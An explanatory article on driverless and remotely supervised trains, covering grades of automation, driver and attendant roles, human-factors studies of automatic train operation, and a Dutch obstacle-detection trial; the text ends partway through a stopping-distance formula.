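# Human supervision and remote operation of driverless trains

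## What a train driver does and how automation divides the work

A driverless train runs with nobody controlling it from the cab. Computers on the train and beside the track start it, regulate its speed and stop it at platforms, while people supervise from a control centre, sometimes with help from staff on board. Cities have run metro lines this way for decades. Ordinary railways, where passenger trains share the track with freight and pass over level crossings, still have a driver in nearly every cab, although several European countries and Russia are now testing trains designed to run without one.

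Railways usually automate only some of a driver's tasks at a time. The remaining tasks may fall to a driver who now mostly watches, an attendant, or a person at a desk many kilometres away. Safety depends largely on whether a person or machine still does each of the driver's original tasks.

### The driver's tasks

A driver obeys signals, controls speed, watches the track, handles the doors, notices faults, talks to the traffic controller (the person who sets routes and authorises train movements) and acts in emergencies. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes this work in detail for one Swedish passenger train, the X52 Regina, on the Iron Ore Line in northern Sweden. A researcher rode along in ordinary service and recorded the routine, and the drivers then checked the description.

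A driver's work begins well before departure. The driver starts the on-board systems, tests the radio and the service, emergency and parking brakes, opens and closes every outside door, and checks the fire extinguishers. The driver then walks along the train to look for leaks, worn brakes and loose equipment. They also read the latest speed restrictions and any safety orders, which are instructions from traffic control that differ from the timetable or normal procedure.

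Once under way, the driver keeps the speed within a narrow band by accelerating to its upper edge and coasting down to the lower one, which saves energy. At a station, the driver releases the doors on the platform side, watches the passengers through the window or on a camera screen, and confirms that the doors have locked before moving off. Between stations, the driver alternates between watching the view outside (signals, switch positions, animals, people near the track, road vehicles on level crossings) and checking the instruments inside. The driver also notices some problems without a display. A cracked rail may cause a jolt, and a fault in the overhead line may cause sparks. Crushed leaves make the rails slippery, so drivers brake earlier in autumn. In winter they sometimes climb out and try to clear snow and ice.

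If something dangerous lies on the track, the driver brakes at once, calls the traffic controller and reports the position. The control centre stops other traffic, cuts the traction power if necessary and tells the driver when it is safe to go on. In a fire or an evacuation, the driver works with the on-board staff, who fight the fire, give first aid and lead people out. This account covers one type of train on one line, and metro drivers deal with less snow, but it gives a fair idea of how much of a driver's work is unrelated to traction and brakes.

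### Automatic protection and automatic driving

Automatic train protection (ATP) brakes a train that goes too fast or passes the point it is allowed to reach. On the Swedish line, it first warns the driver of excess speed, then applies the brakes if the speed stays too high. The standard European form of ATP is the European Train Control System (ETCS). EUG's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023), a specification from an association of railways that use the European signalling standards, states that ETCS keeps the train within its speed and movement limits, so that it proceeds only when the trackside equipment allows it.

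Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train. It receives the journey's stops and times and data about the line, calculates the most energy-efficient way to keep to the timetable, and controls the traction and brakes. The speeds it calculates always stay within the limits that ETCS enforces. EUG states that ATO is "not a safety critical system" and assigns every safety requirement to other equipment, above all to ETCS. ATO may therefore drive only where ETCS is protecting the train. If an error in the driving software causes the train to approach a stop signal too fast, ATP applies the brakes whatever ATO has commanded.

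This division of labour works well against collisions between trains. The signalling system locates trains through track equipment that detects them or through the positions they report. It authorises a following train only up to a point short of the one in front, and ATP enforces that limit. Neither method of locating trains detects a fallen tree or a person on the track. The limit may therefore remain perhaps two kilometres beyond the obstacle, and ATP lets the train run towards it at full line speed. Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation Incorporating EU-RAIL Results* that the designers of ETCS did not have obstacle detection in mind. The Czech test train they describe has an extra layer between ETCS and the automation, which lets the train react to an obstacle without any change to the core of ETCS.

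Even the automatic protection against other trains depends on accurate information. Nine people died in 2009 when trains collided near Fort Totten station in Washington, and US accident investigators blamed a maintenance problem in the automatic signalling that keeps trains apart, according to ABC News' *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026).

A driver in the cab can see some obstacles that automatic train protection (ATP) does not detect, such as a fallen tree. But a fast train often needs more distance to stop than its driver can see, especially at night or in a curve, so the driver sometimes sees the tree too late. A fair comparison between automated trains and human drivers takes this limit into account.

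### The Grades of Automation

Railways rate a train's automation by its Grade of Automation (GoA), on a scale from 0 to 4. The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), in its glossary entry *Grade of Automation*, defines the grade by how operations staff and the system share responsibility for the basic functions of running a train. The scale comes from metros. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024) traces it to an international standard, IEC 62290-1, and notes that the grades appeared long after the first lines they describe. The standard's third edition (IEC, 2025) still applies specifically to urban passenger lines, and ERA had to adapt the definition for the main line.

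The table below follows EUG's definitions for grades 1 to 4. GoA0, which EUG leaves out, means driving on sight without ATP, as on many tramways.

| Task | GoA0 (on sight) | GoA1 (manual with ATP) | GoA2 (semi-automated) | GoA3 (driverless, attendant on board) | GoA4 (unattended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to signals and limits | Driver | Driver, with ATP as a backstop | ATO, with ATP as a backstop | ATO, with ATP as a backstop | ATO, with ATP as a backstop |
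| Controlling speed and stopping | Driver | Driver, sometimes with advice on speed | ATO | ATO | ATO |
| Starting from a station | Driver | Driver | Driver gives the command | Attendant or trackside system gives the command | System |
| Watching the track | Driver | Driver | Driver | Detection equipment, or a closed track | Detection equipment, or a closed track |
| Doors | Driver or other staff | Driver or other staff | Driver or system | Attendant or system | System |
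| Noticing faults | Driver | Driver and system | Driver and system | Attendant and system | System, which reports to the trackside |
| Talking to the traffic controller | Driver | Driver | Driver | Attendant | Nobody on board |
| Emergencies and failures | Driver | Driver | Driver takes over | Attendant can take over | Nobody on board can take over |

The largest change comes between GoA2 and GoA3, when there is no longer a driver watching the line ahead. EUG's requirements make a connection to obstacle-detection equipment optional up to GoA2 and mandatory from GoA3. If a GoA2 train lacks valid data for the line ahead, ATO may switch itself off while the train is moving, because the driver can take over, whereas a GoA3 or GoA4 train must stop. After an ATO failure, EUG requires that staff be able to drive the train manually under ETCS at GoA1 and GoA2, but makes this optional at the higher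 grades. A train could apparently meet the GoA4 requirements with no provision for manual driving.

The railways behind the document have agreed only on the requirements for GoA1 and GoA2. The document includes the GoA3 and GoA4 requirements for information, and these are unfinished in places. For example, ATO must disengage when an unprotected level crossing appears on the driver's display, and EUG applies this rule to GoA4 too, although a GoA4 train has no driver to read the display.

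### The people the grade leaves out

From a train's grade one can work out, at least in principle, who is on board and what they are there to do. One cannot work out who supervises the train from elsewhere. EUG defines GoA4 as operation with no staff on board competent to run the train, yet its own requirements keep calling on people:

- A train that overshoots its stopping point by too much stands with its doors closed until staff or the trackside system command otherwise.
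- After a fire or smoke alarm, automatic running resumes only when authorised staff give a safety command.
- A train that has stopped because of a failure waits for instructions or authorisation from the trackside.
- If the railway has shut the automatic service down, a designated person has to release each train from the station or other safe place where it stopped.

The grade of automation does not specify how many staff support the trains, where they are based, or how quickly they can respond. Two railways could both run GoA4 trains even if one had a well-staffed control room and crews stationed along the line and the other had only one operator and a van.

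In practice, the labels are used even more loosely. In September 2025, staff at the Dutch railway's headquarters in Utrecht controlled a train 120 kilometres away, between Enschede and Hengelo. Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, called the remote driving in this demonstration GoA1. That label makes sense if the grade describes only how human and machine divide the work, since a human drove the train, but EUG's table places the GoA1 driver in the cab.

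Russian Railways runs a Lastochka electric train on autopilot on the Moscow Central Circle, a passenger line around the inner city, and puts it at the third of four levels of automation. The train had covered 200,000 kilometres in two years by August 2026, according to *Десять поездов МЦК планируется оснастить беспилотным управлением до конца года* (Агентство городских новостей «Москва», 2026). A driver still sits in the cab to supervise and work the doors, which by EUG's definitions looks more like GoA2. Tests of the fourth level began on the line in August 2026, and the developers intend one operator in a control centre to watch up to four trains, according to *В Москве начали тестировать полностью беспилотный поезд "Ласточка"* (Мамаев, 2026).

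"Remote operation" can mean several jobs, including monitoring, assistance on request and remote driving. A remote operator is a person away from the train who watches, helps or drives it. In monitoring, the operator watches trains that drive themselves and can stop them. In assistance on request, the operator provides a decision or a command when the train meets a situation that its automation cannot resolve, while the automation keeps driving. In remote driving, the operator controls traction and brakes from a distance, usually by video. Most plans for GoA4 assume remote supervision, which combines monitoring and assistance. The Dutch operators in the GoA1 demonstration drove remotely, which demands far more of the video link and the operator than remote supervision does.

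### Closed metros and open railways

Whether a train can run without a driver watching the track depends heavily on what can get onto the track. *Global Metro Figures* (2025), from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), counts only urban railways with an exclusive right-of-way. These lines have no level crossings or freight trains, and tunnels, viaducts or fences keep most people off them. Many automated lines also have platform screen doors, which are walls along the platform edge with doors that open only when a train is standing behind them. Because metros protect people mainly by keeping them off the track, there is much less need to watch for them from the train.

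GoA4 is an established technology on this kind of railway. The world had 1,686 kilometres of GoA4 line in 2023, though GoA4 metros made up only 9% of all metro route length, according to figures from UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger in Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030*. By 2026 the total had passed 2,300 kilometres, about 1,000 of them in China, according to RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*. RATP Dev operates metros and has an interest in promoting them, but even its account describes many people still working in control centres, in maintenance and among the passengers in stations.

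The United States has moved more slowly. Almost every transit system there still requires an operator on board, and Honolulu has the most extensive driverless line. In April 2026, Washington's transit board backed a nearly $1 billion plan that could allow Red Line trains to run with nobody in the cab from 2033 at the earliest. The plan includes barriers to keep passengers off the tracks. The system's chief executive, Randy Clarke, told the Associated Press that workers would still have to maintain the tracks and respond to emergencies.

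In the same ABC News report, Baruch Feigenbaum of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues that a train on fixed rails should be much easier to automate than a road vehicle, which faces obstacles from all sides. This is surely right for a fenced metro but less convincing for an open railway, where some of the same obstacles appear and the train can neither swerve nor stop quickly. Gurnik and colleagues describe the difficulties of automating regional lines: ageing infrastructure, freight and passenger trains on the same track, no barrier alongside it, and frequent unprotected level crossings. Cattle wander onto such lines, and road vehicles get stuck on them.

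GoA2 on main lines has had a complete European specification since 2023, which allows equipment from different suppliers to work together. GoA3 and GoA4 are still being demonstrated, with test trains in Czechia, the Netherlands, Germany and Russia. Claij (2026) reports in *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein* that Siemens Mobility, the German railway Deutsche Bahn and their partners announced in September 2026 that they had shown GoA4 to be technically possible on regular railway infrastructure. The project itself has a narrower goal, which Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German programme for digital railways, gives as driverless shunting and stabling trips (moving trains around yards and parking them between duties), along with automatic start-up and shutdown. Automating these jobs is useful where drivers are scarce, but they are much less demanding than carrying passengers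 at speed over a level crossing.

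## Drivers and attendants who stay on board

At GoA2 the driver mostly watches the track, so the railway doesn't have to pay for obstacle detection. But people are bad at paying attention to a machine for hours when they rarely have to intervene. At GoA3 the railway replaces the driver with an attendant, who looks after the passengers.

### A journey at GoA2

East Japan Railway (JR East), which runs many of Tokyo's commuter lines, plans to start using automatic train operation (ATO) on the Keihin-Tohoku and Negishi lines on 19 December 2026. railf.jp's *JR東日本，京浜東北・根岸線における自動列車運転装置（ATO）の使用を12月19日から開始* (2026) describes how a train will run from one station to the next. Trackside equipment signals that the train may leave, and a crew member presses a departure button on the driving desk. ATO then accelerates and brakes the train, allowing for gradients, curves and speed limits, and stops it within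 a few tens of centimetres of its mark. The crew open and close the doors.

Between stations the driver no longer needs to touch the controls, but must be ready to. According to Lo, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, the driver must take over on sections of line where ATO may not drive, and when ATO fails. If the driver does nothing, the emergency brakes come on. The driver can also override ATO at any time by braking, for instance on seeing a person on the track. Nothing forces the driver to act in that case, because the automation does not detect the person.

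The same researchers used published research to predict how GoA2 would change each duty they had recorded on the Swedish Iron Ore Line, where drivers still control the train by hand. ATO would take over ordinary driving and catching up after a delay. The traffic management system, the software in which controllers plan train movements, would send new timings to the train, and ATO would recalculate its speeds. On slippery rails, ATO would limit the braking force to keep the wheels from locking. The driver would make fewer decisions, but more of them would concern safety.

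The on-board staff's work changes less. On the Swedish trains, an attendant helps the driver close the doors, but at GoA2 the driver closes them alone. The attendant still watches the platform, which matters more than before because the automation cannot ensure that nobody is caught in a door or in the gap beside the train.

Lo and colleagues also expect GoA2 drivers to focus more on the train's systems and displays and less on the track. If they are right, this is a serious weakness, because watching the track is the main safety task that GoA2 leaves entirely to the driver. Their Swedish analysis is a forecast, though, and they want it checked through expert workshops or field observations.

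### Why watching a machine is hard

Researchers use the term underload for having too little to do to stay alert. Controlling the speed by hand keeps drivers' attention on the line because they have to look ahead to know when to brake. ATO removes that reason to look, and drivers grow bored, tired and less vigilant (less able to keep paying attention over a long period). Lo and colleagues link boredom and monotony to incidents on GoA2 metro lines, including one at Notting Hill Gate on the London Underground in 2018. The errors in such incidents include missed hazards, mistakes with the doors and slow responses to emergencies. Some cabs have a vigilance pedal that the driver must press regularly, but a driver can do that out of habit without looking at the track.

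Skills also fade when people stop using them. A driver who seldom controls the speed may lose the feel for braking and the detailed knowledge of the route, and then suddenly need both after a failure. While a railway has only a few trains with ATO, drivers can instead forget how the system works, because they learn it in training and then go back to driving by hand.

Drivers can trust ATO too much or too little. When it performs well for months, they may stop checking it. Lo and colleagues cite a 2019 derailment on the Bucharest metro to which over-trust and software limitations both contributed. Drivers who trust ATO too little interfere with it. In tests at the Dutch passenger railway, Nederlandse Spoorwegen (NS), drivers sometimes intervened because they could not tell what the system was doing.

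Drivers can also be mistaken about whether the train is in manual or automatic operation, which is called mode confusion. A driver who wrongly believes that ATO is engaged may wait for it to brake for a station, and ATP does not stop a train at the platform.

Most of the remedies give the driver something to do. NS's simulator research raised the possibility of restricting ATO to set periods, and Lo and colleagues mention aids for drivers who spend more than ten minutes at a time under ATO. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) recommend alternating between monitoring and manual driving within a shift, which would also keep skills fresh. A little experimental evidence supports this kind of approach. In the British study *A pilot study of low workload in train drivers*, Robinson, Waters and colleagues (2015) tried a countermeasure during a monotonous simulated drive. It seemed to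 raise the drivers' workload and reduce their self-rated fatigue. Their training simulator measured reaction times only coarsely, so it is unclear whether the drivers also reacted faster.

Much of the benefit of automatic train operation comes from every train running in the same predictable way, so a railway loses some of that benefit whenever a driver takes the controls for practice.

### Simulator experiments in Germany

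DLR has studied these effects for years in train simulators. Brandenburger and Jipp (2017), in *Effects of Expertise for Automatic Train Operations*, measured how fast 26 train drivers reacted to unexpected critical events with manual and with automatic speed control. Brandenburger, Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in Railway Operations*, examined workload. They considered a German railway where one automatic system sets the routes and another drives the trains, so both the signaller and the driver have less to do by hand.

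*From GoA2 to Remote Operation* (Naumann and Brandenburger, 2021) summarises the programme and cites both papers as evidence that GoA2 has unfavourable effects on workload, fatigue and performance. One of DLR's own experiments does not support the claim about fatigue. *Countering Train Driver Fatigue in Automatic Train Operation* (Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann, 2017) used physiological measurements and drivers' own ratings to assess 26 drivers in manual and automated driving during a two-hour simulator study. The drivers became significantly more tired over time, but automation made no detectable difference.

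The evidence that GoA2 slows drivers' reactions looks stronger than the evidence that it tires them more than manual driving does. Two hours in a simulator may tire anyone, whether or not they control the speed. Alternatively, the harm may take longer to appear, since a driver in real service may go for months without having to step in, and an afternoon's experiment with a few dozen people cannot reproduce that.

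DLR also studied automation above GoA2. In *Task-induced fatigue when implementing high grades of railway automation*, Brandenburger, Naumann and Jipp (2019) compared train drivers with control-centre staff who support highly automated trains remotely. The control-centre staff reported a significantly higher workload. The problem for GoA2 drivers is having too little to do, and the researchers concluded that high grades of automation might relieve the long-standing problem of fatigue among drivers.

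### A Dutch simulation of the whole team

Automating the cab also changes the jobs of the people a driver works with. Lo and colleagues report a simulation at the Utrecht facilities of ProRail, which manages the Dutch tracks. It covered the line from Hoofddorp to Weesp, which includes the station at Schiphol Airport. Seven drivers, thirteen traffic controllers and six network controllers took part over seven days. A network controller oversees several traffic controllers' areas, and reroutes, replans or cancels trains when the timetable is disrupted. Each day's team had one driver, two traffic controllers and one network controller, with a simulation expert filling in when somebody was ill.

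Each team first worked through two situations without ATO. In one, several trains ran six to ten minutes late and delayed others. In the other, trains ran normally for ten minutes before a police intervention held a train at Schiphol and a switch failed at Diemen Zuid. After lunch and a short training session, the team repeated both situations with every train running at GoA2. The participants rated their workload on a seven-point scale after each run, and their trust in automation on a five-point scale at the start and end of the day.

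| Role | Workload with late trains, without and with ATO | Workload in the disruption, without and with ATO | Trust, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 3.3, then 3.0 | 3.0, then 3.2 | 3.5, then 3.4 |
| Traffic controller | 2.8, then 3.6 | 3.6, then 4.0 | 3.5, then 3.1 |
| Network controller | 2.2, then 3.3 | 3.5, then 4.0 | 3.7, then 3.1 |

The controllers' workload was significantly higher with ATO. The difference was clear when trains ran late but not statistically significant during the disruption. Trust fell from 3.5 to 3.2 across the whole group, with no significant difference between roles.

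The extra work came from the way ATO uses the timetable. When a Dutch passenger train runs late today, the traffic controller changes when its route is set and leaves the planned times alone. An ATO train drives to the planned times, so somebody has to change the plan itself. That job passed to the network controllers, who do not normally do it. The traffic management system in the simulation gave them little help because it neither detected conflicts between trains nor proposed solutions. Another difficulty was that ATO works in seconds, while Dutch controllers plan in minutes. The controllers said they could not accept the system in this form for daily use.

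The order of the runs probably favoured ATO, because participants had already met each situation once before they tried it with ATO. All three groups tended to agree that this made it easier, yet the controllers' workload still rose. On the other hand, the controllers had little practice with the new functions, and the software was still in development and had faults. Only five of the traffic controllers and none of the network controllers knew the area beforehand. The result suggests that ATO may be hard to fit to Dutch procedures, but countries that divide the controllers' work differently may not have the same trouble.

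The figures for drivers are much less informative. All seven were test drivers who had used ATO before, and they drove with it for only about an hour in the study. Only three rated their workload with ATO when trains ran late. The simulator could not yet reproduce an emergency, so the drivers never faced the sudden takeover that most worries researchers. Some found the work harder simply because the simulated track had no location signs. The researchers also left out all performance data because of technical faults.

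Afterwards, the drivers named boredom, reduced attention and loss of skill as risks. Some wanted the display to show when ATO intended to brake, because they would still be responsible for the train and might be blamed for the system's errors. Five of the seven accepted that ATO might have to become compulsory, at least in some areas, for the railway to benefit. Yet some drivers might leave the profession if they had to use it all the time, which would worsen the shortage on a railway that automates because it cannot find enough drivers.

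### What an attendant can do

A GoA3 attendant is free to walk through the train. On London's Docklands Light Railway, the best-known example, trains drive themselves while an attendant, called a passenger service agent, works the doors, checks tickets and helps passengers. If the automation fails, the attendant opens a driving desk at the front and drives the train manually.

GoA3 is unusual. Hiraguri and Fujita (2022), in *Introduction of Automatic Train Operation system in JAPAN*, put the number of GoA3 lines outside Japan at about ten, compared with about 350 at GoA2 and 140 at GoA4. Japan had one GoA3 line. Most railways that have removed the driver from the cab therefore run trains with no staff on board. Trains on a closed metro can usually run without an attendant, so the decision to keep one is largely about passengers and how to handle breakdowns.

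A person in a control centre can make announcements, look through the on-board cameras and call an ambulance, but many of the on-board duties that Lo and colleagues listed in Sweden need someone on the train. Staff find fires and extinguish them while they are still small. They stop bleeding, give cardiopulmonary resuscitation and, on some trains, use a defibrillator. They help wheelchair users on and off, and deal with passengers who threaten others. In an evacuation they help to find the safest way out, which may be through a door to the platform, through a window or down to the track, and they take special care of children and disabled people. A lone attendant on a long train, however, may need minutes to reach the right carriage.

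In *Automation in Railway*, DLR researchers Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich (2024) describe a plan for GoA3 trains that a remote operator can drive during a disruption, with help from an attendant on board. This attendant needs fewer driving skills than the one in London, but the train then depends on a connection to the control centre.

### Japan's GoA2.5

Japan has added a grade between GoA2 and GoA3. At GoA2.5, an employee without a driving licence sits at the front of the train, where the driver would be. In *鉄道における自動運転技術検討会のとりまとめ*, Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT, 2022) says this attendant's basic duties are to make an emergency stop on seeing something wrong ahead and to lead passengers out in an emergency. Depending on the equipment, the attendant may also work the doors, check that it is safe to leave, enter the command to start, and stop the train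 after a strange noise or an unusual jolt.

If the train has stopped in a tunnel or on a bridge, where passengers would find it hard to get out, a controller gives instructions and the attendant enters them into the system. ATO, rather than the attendant, then drives the train to a better place and stops it there. The attendant can help to correct a bad stop at a platform in the same way, or the railway can send a driver.

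This grade exists largely to save money. Hiraguri and Fujita explain that Japanese rules expected driverless trains to run under automatic train control, a form of ATP that sends information to the train continuously. More than 90% of the country's train protection is a cheaper form that updates the train only when it passes a beacon on the track, and replacing it on quiet rural lines would cost far too much. The cheaper form does not check a train's speed from a standstill and can be slow to update the train when a signal suddenly changes to stop.

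Kyushu Railway (JR Kyushu) dealt with these gaps partly by giving ATO some safety functions, whereas ATO has none in the European design. The new equipment checks the speed from the moment the train starts. The attendant at the front covers much of what remains, including making an emergency stop if a special warning signal appears. Besides assisting passengers, the GoA2.5 attendant therefore does part of the work that more expensive equipment would do elsewhere.

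JR Kyushu introduced the system on Fukuoka's Kashii Line, which is 25 kilometres long and has 16 stations and 46 level crossings, according to Fukuoka Now. Engineers first tuned the system over 2,500 kilometres of test running and 1,000 station stops. From the end of 2020, passenger trains on part of the line ran automatically with a licensed driver on board. MLIT dates the start of GoA2.5 service to 16 March 2024. Before the launch, Fukuoka Now reported that the company expected a falling population to make drivers hard to recruit. According to Fukuoka Now's *JR Kyushu to Expand Driverless Train Operations*, the company now plans to spend about ¥3 billion on extending the system to parts of the Kagoshima and Nippo main lines by late 2027, again starting with drivers on board.

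GoA2.5 makes it easier to find staff, but it does not remove the vigilance problem. The attendant still has to watch a track on which nothing usually happens, and cannot break the monotony by driving manually. The attendant works the doors and checks departures at each station, but has only the track to watch between stations, where the train is moving fastest.

### JR East's plans

JR East plans to go further. On 8 December 2026 it announced that it would introduce GoA3 in the mid-2030s on the Yamanote Line, a loop around central Tokyo, and on the Joetsu Shinkansen, a bullet-train line to Niigata. The company expects to be the first in the world to run driverless trains on an ordinary urban railway and on a bullet-train line. Driverless metros are much older, but most have had a closed track from the start.

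railf.jp's *JR東日本，2030年代中ごろに山手線と上越新幹線でドライバレス運転（GOA3）を実現へ* (2026) gives the timetable for the 34.5-kilometre Yamanote Line:

- JR East introduces ATO in about 2028.
- By about 2030, trains run at GoA2 with a single crew member.
- By about 2031, a radio-based control system allows a more capable ATO, which can adjust the gaps between trains after a delay and take commands from the control centre.
- In about 2035, GoA3 begins.

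In September 2024, JR East also planned to run trains at GoA2 on 60.8 kilometres of the Joetsu Shinkansen in the 2028 financial year, according to smart-mobility.jp's *JR東日本が上越新幹線に自動運転を導入。無人運転「ドライバレス運転」を実現へ*. A year later, empty trains were to start running without any staff on the 5.1 kilometres between Niigata station and the depot. Testing unattended running there first is sensible because a failure would not strand passengers.

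*JR East Eyes Driverless Operations by around 2035* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the GoA3 attendants will not need a driver's qualification. They will make announcements, work the doors, help the control centre when something goes wrong and guide evacuations. They will not have to sit at the front, because JR East plans to use stereo cameras there to detect obstacles and reduce the harm from a collision. The table compares their role with those of the GoA2 driver and the GoA2.5 attendant.

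| | GoA2 driver | GoA2.5 attendant | GoA3 attendant in JR East's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place on the train | Front cab | Front cab | Need not be at the front |
| Driver's licence | Yes | No | Not required |
| Watches the track | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drives by hand after a failure | Yes | No | Not part of the job |
| Leads an evacuation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

JR East hopes to go on to GoA4 on its conventional lines, so even the attendant may be temporary.

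### Skipping GoA2 or keeping the driver

Naumann and Brandenburger suggest that railways may do better with GoA3 than GoA2. They argue that GoA2 adds little capacity and gives the driver a job that suits people badly. In their version of GoA3, a train that runs into difficulty automatically calls a remote operator, who diagnoses the fault or drives the train remotely. The operator also plans, communicates and monitors traffic in the area, and so should have more to do than a GoA2 driver.

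Naumann and Brandenburger are probably right about the driver's job, even though their own fatigue experiment showed no extra tiredness. Their argument about capacity is harder to judge. In the Dutch simulation, traffic controllers thought that ATO could make trains more predictable and arrival times more accurate, but that the extra replanning outweighed these benefits. Moving to GoA3 would not remove that work, because a driverless train also follows the planned times. GoA2 also lets a railway test its automation for years with somebody in the cab who can take over, a use that their argument leaves out. JR Kyushu and JR East have both made GoA2 a stage towards running without drivers.

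A larger difficulty is that under GoA3 no driver watches the track ahead. Even a bored driver notices some obstacles, though sometimes late. On a closed metro there are so few obstacles to notice that losing the driver's lookout adds almost no risk. On a line with 46 level crossings, the change is safe only if the detection equipment notices obstacles at least as well as an inattentive driver.

Lo and colleagues cite research showing that unplanned events such as obstructions and equipment failures are frequent and often need human judgement. A qualified driver on board can inspect a broken-down train and drive it away. Under the MLIT framework for GoA3 and GoA4, a train that can move only under manual control has to wait until the railway sends a driver. Remote driving could shorten the wait if the connection and cameras still work.

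A qualified driver on board does not have to watch the track all day. Attendants on the Docklands Light Railway can drive, but they spend most of their time with passengers. Where equipment or a closed track safely removes the need for someone to watch the line ahead, this seems a better use of a qualified person than GoA2. Because these attendants seldom drive, they need regular practice, and the railway has to pay for training that JR Kyushu and JR East hope to avoid.

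## How a driverless train detects trouble and stops

Without a driver, equipment has to detect an obstacle, determine whether it is in the way and apply the brakes. On a closed metro, this equipment can be very simple. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (Herrmann, Chenkov and colleagues, 2026) explains that driverless underground trains in Nuremberg carry a bracket just above the track, which folds back when it hits something. The bracket detects an object only once the train reaches it, which may be good enough where almost nothing gets onto the track.

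A train on an open railway has to detect people and vehicles from a distance. The Dutch passenger railway NS and the Spanish train builder CAF tested a system for this in 2025. In *Results of automatically stabling a train*, Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026) describe how it works and how it performed. They work for NS and CAF, so these are the developers' own results.

### From the camera to the brakes

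The Dutch train carried two sets of sensors. One was a stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing the slightly different pictures from two cameras mounted side by side. The other included a LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, and short-range, zoom and thermal cameras. Only the stereo camera could stop the train during the moving tests, because the engineers doubted the reliability of the LiDAR set and did not want less-tested software to distract from the rest of the trial.

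The stereo camera takes ten pictures a second. A neural network, trained on 8,835 pictures from the train's own tests, searches each one for people, trains, road vehicles and buffer stops (the barriers at the end of a track). It was not trained to find fallen trees or cows. Software then follows each object from one picture to the next, which removes many momentary errors, and calculates its distance ahead and its distance from the middle of the track. This calculation requires the track's course, which a second neural network estimates from the picture, but only as far as the first switch.

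A central module on the train then sorts the objects by their distance from the track:

- If an object is on the track or within 0.5 metres of it, the train has to stop.
- If it is between 0.5 and 1.5 metres away, the train slows down until it has passed.
- If it is further away, the train carries on as normal.

The module places each object somewhat closer than the camera indicates. If an obstacle is on the track, the module moves the end of the train's permitted run to a point before it, much as a red signal would. ATO brakes for this point as it would for any other end point, so the engineers did not have to modify ATO. If an obstacle comes within 15 metres, the module bypasses ATO and applies the full service brake, the strongest ordinary braking.

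Classifying the object ahead matters mainly for what happens after the train stops. A train that stops in front of a buffer stop may have finished its journey, and one that stops behind another train may be about to couple to it.

Germany's AutomatedTrain project, which automates trips between yards and stations, does not classify objects in its safety functions. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025) explains that, given current standards, the project plans no safety functions based on machine learning. The train therefore reacts the same way to every object on the track. It compares sensor data with a digital map so that it does not brake for signal posts or other fixed equipment. This approach should cope better with the tree and the cow, though it may also stop the train for harmless rubbish. The train also sounds its horn, which may get a person off the track before the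 train could have stopped.

### Faults that end automatic running

If the camera fails, the train has no way to tell an empty track from a blocked one. The Dutch train therefore checks four conditions before and during every movement:

- The central module has a connection to the detection equipment.
- It has a connection to the system that locates the train.
- That system has a valid reference point, which is a beacon in the track whose position appears on the train's digital map.
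- Nobody has taken manual control, either in the cab or remotely.

Losing any of the first three conditions triggers the emergency brake. Switching to manual control also ends automatic running but does not trigger the emergency brake, because a person is now driving. The train applies the full service brake instead for some partial failures, for example when the detection equipment is still connected but reports that detection is not working. It reports this after one cycle (a tenth of a second) without a new picture or result.

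A location fault stops the train because the module converts each obstacle's position into a distance from the last beacon. If the train's calculated position is wrong, it may also stop in the wrong place. In the tests, the train braked after faults in the detection computer and the location system. After a location fault, it remained stopped until it had a valid position again.

These checks catch only faults that the equipment can detect. If the camera is working but the neural network misses a person, all four conditions still hold and the train keeps going.

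### The trial between Hengelo and Enschede

NS and CAF ran the trial on an eight-kilometre stretch of double track in the east of the Netherlands that carries regional, intercity, international and freight trains. The stretch has a line speed of 125 km/h and three protected level crossings. Between June and September 2025 the train completed 49 automatic runs, covering about 392 kilometres in 9 hours and 45 minutes. It carried no passengers, but a safety driver, a test supervisor and a test leader were on board for every run. All the runs took place in daylight, mostly in dry weather.

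The train kept to its timetable, stopped in the right places, coupled to another train and uncoupled, and shut itself down. The first week went badly, partly because the engineers had updated several systems at once and could not easily tell which one had caused a problem. The safety driver had to step in when the train approached obstacles, lost its location or failed to restart after a station stop. The system was reasonably stable by the start of the second and final week, and the collision avoidance needed no intervention after that. The total of 49 excludes runs that staff drove by hand because of technical or operational restrictions, so it is a poor measure of how often attempted runs succeeded.

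The obstacle detection tests were much narrower than the trial as a whole. Staff placed a mannequin on a track in the Enschede yard and let the train approach at 20 km/h, in dry weather and daylight. They also tested detection in a private yard at Amersfoort, mostly with the train standing still. The train stopped at least 15 metres from buffer stops and other trains, and the researchers recorded no case of it missing a real obstacle.

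That is encouraging, but few tests used a person-shaped obstacle. Braakman and colleagues mention at least ten runs with mannequins. Even if the system succeeded in ten out of ten runs, it could still miss one person in four, at the usual 95% confidence level. The mannequin wore an adult-size reflective vest to represent a railway worker in a yard. A child or a trespasser in dark clothes is probably harder to detect. In a separate check on 600 pictures, the neural network missed some objects, mainly distant ones and those in crowds or groups of parked vehicles.

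Braakman and colleagues considered only what they call "happy flow" conditions, in which nothing else goes wrong. They left out night-time, severe weather, train and track failures, emergencies and preparing the train before its first trip. They state that the result is not a complete system ready for service.

### How far ahead the train needs to see

In good daylight, the stereo camera consistently detected people up to 50 metres away, and trains and buffer stops up to 70 metres away. The LiDAR set detected people up to 70 metres away, and trains and buffer stops up to 90 metres away, but only in tests with the train standing still. The zoom camera detected objects even further away, but beyond 90 metres too few laser pulses came back to measure their positions.

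Whether these ranges are long enough depends on the train's speed. A train needs the distance

d = vt + v²/(2a)

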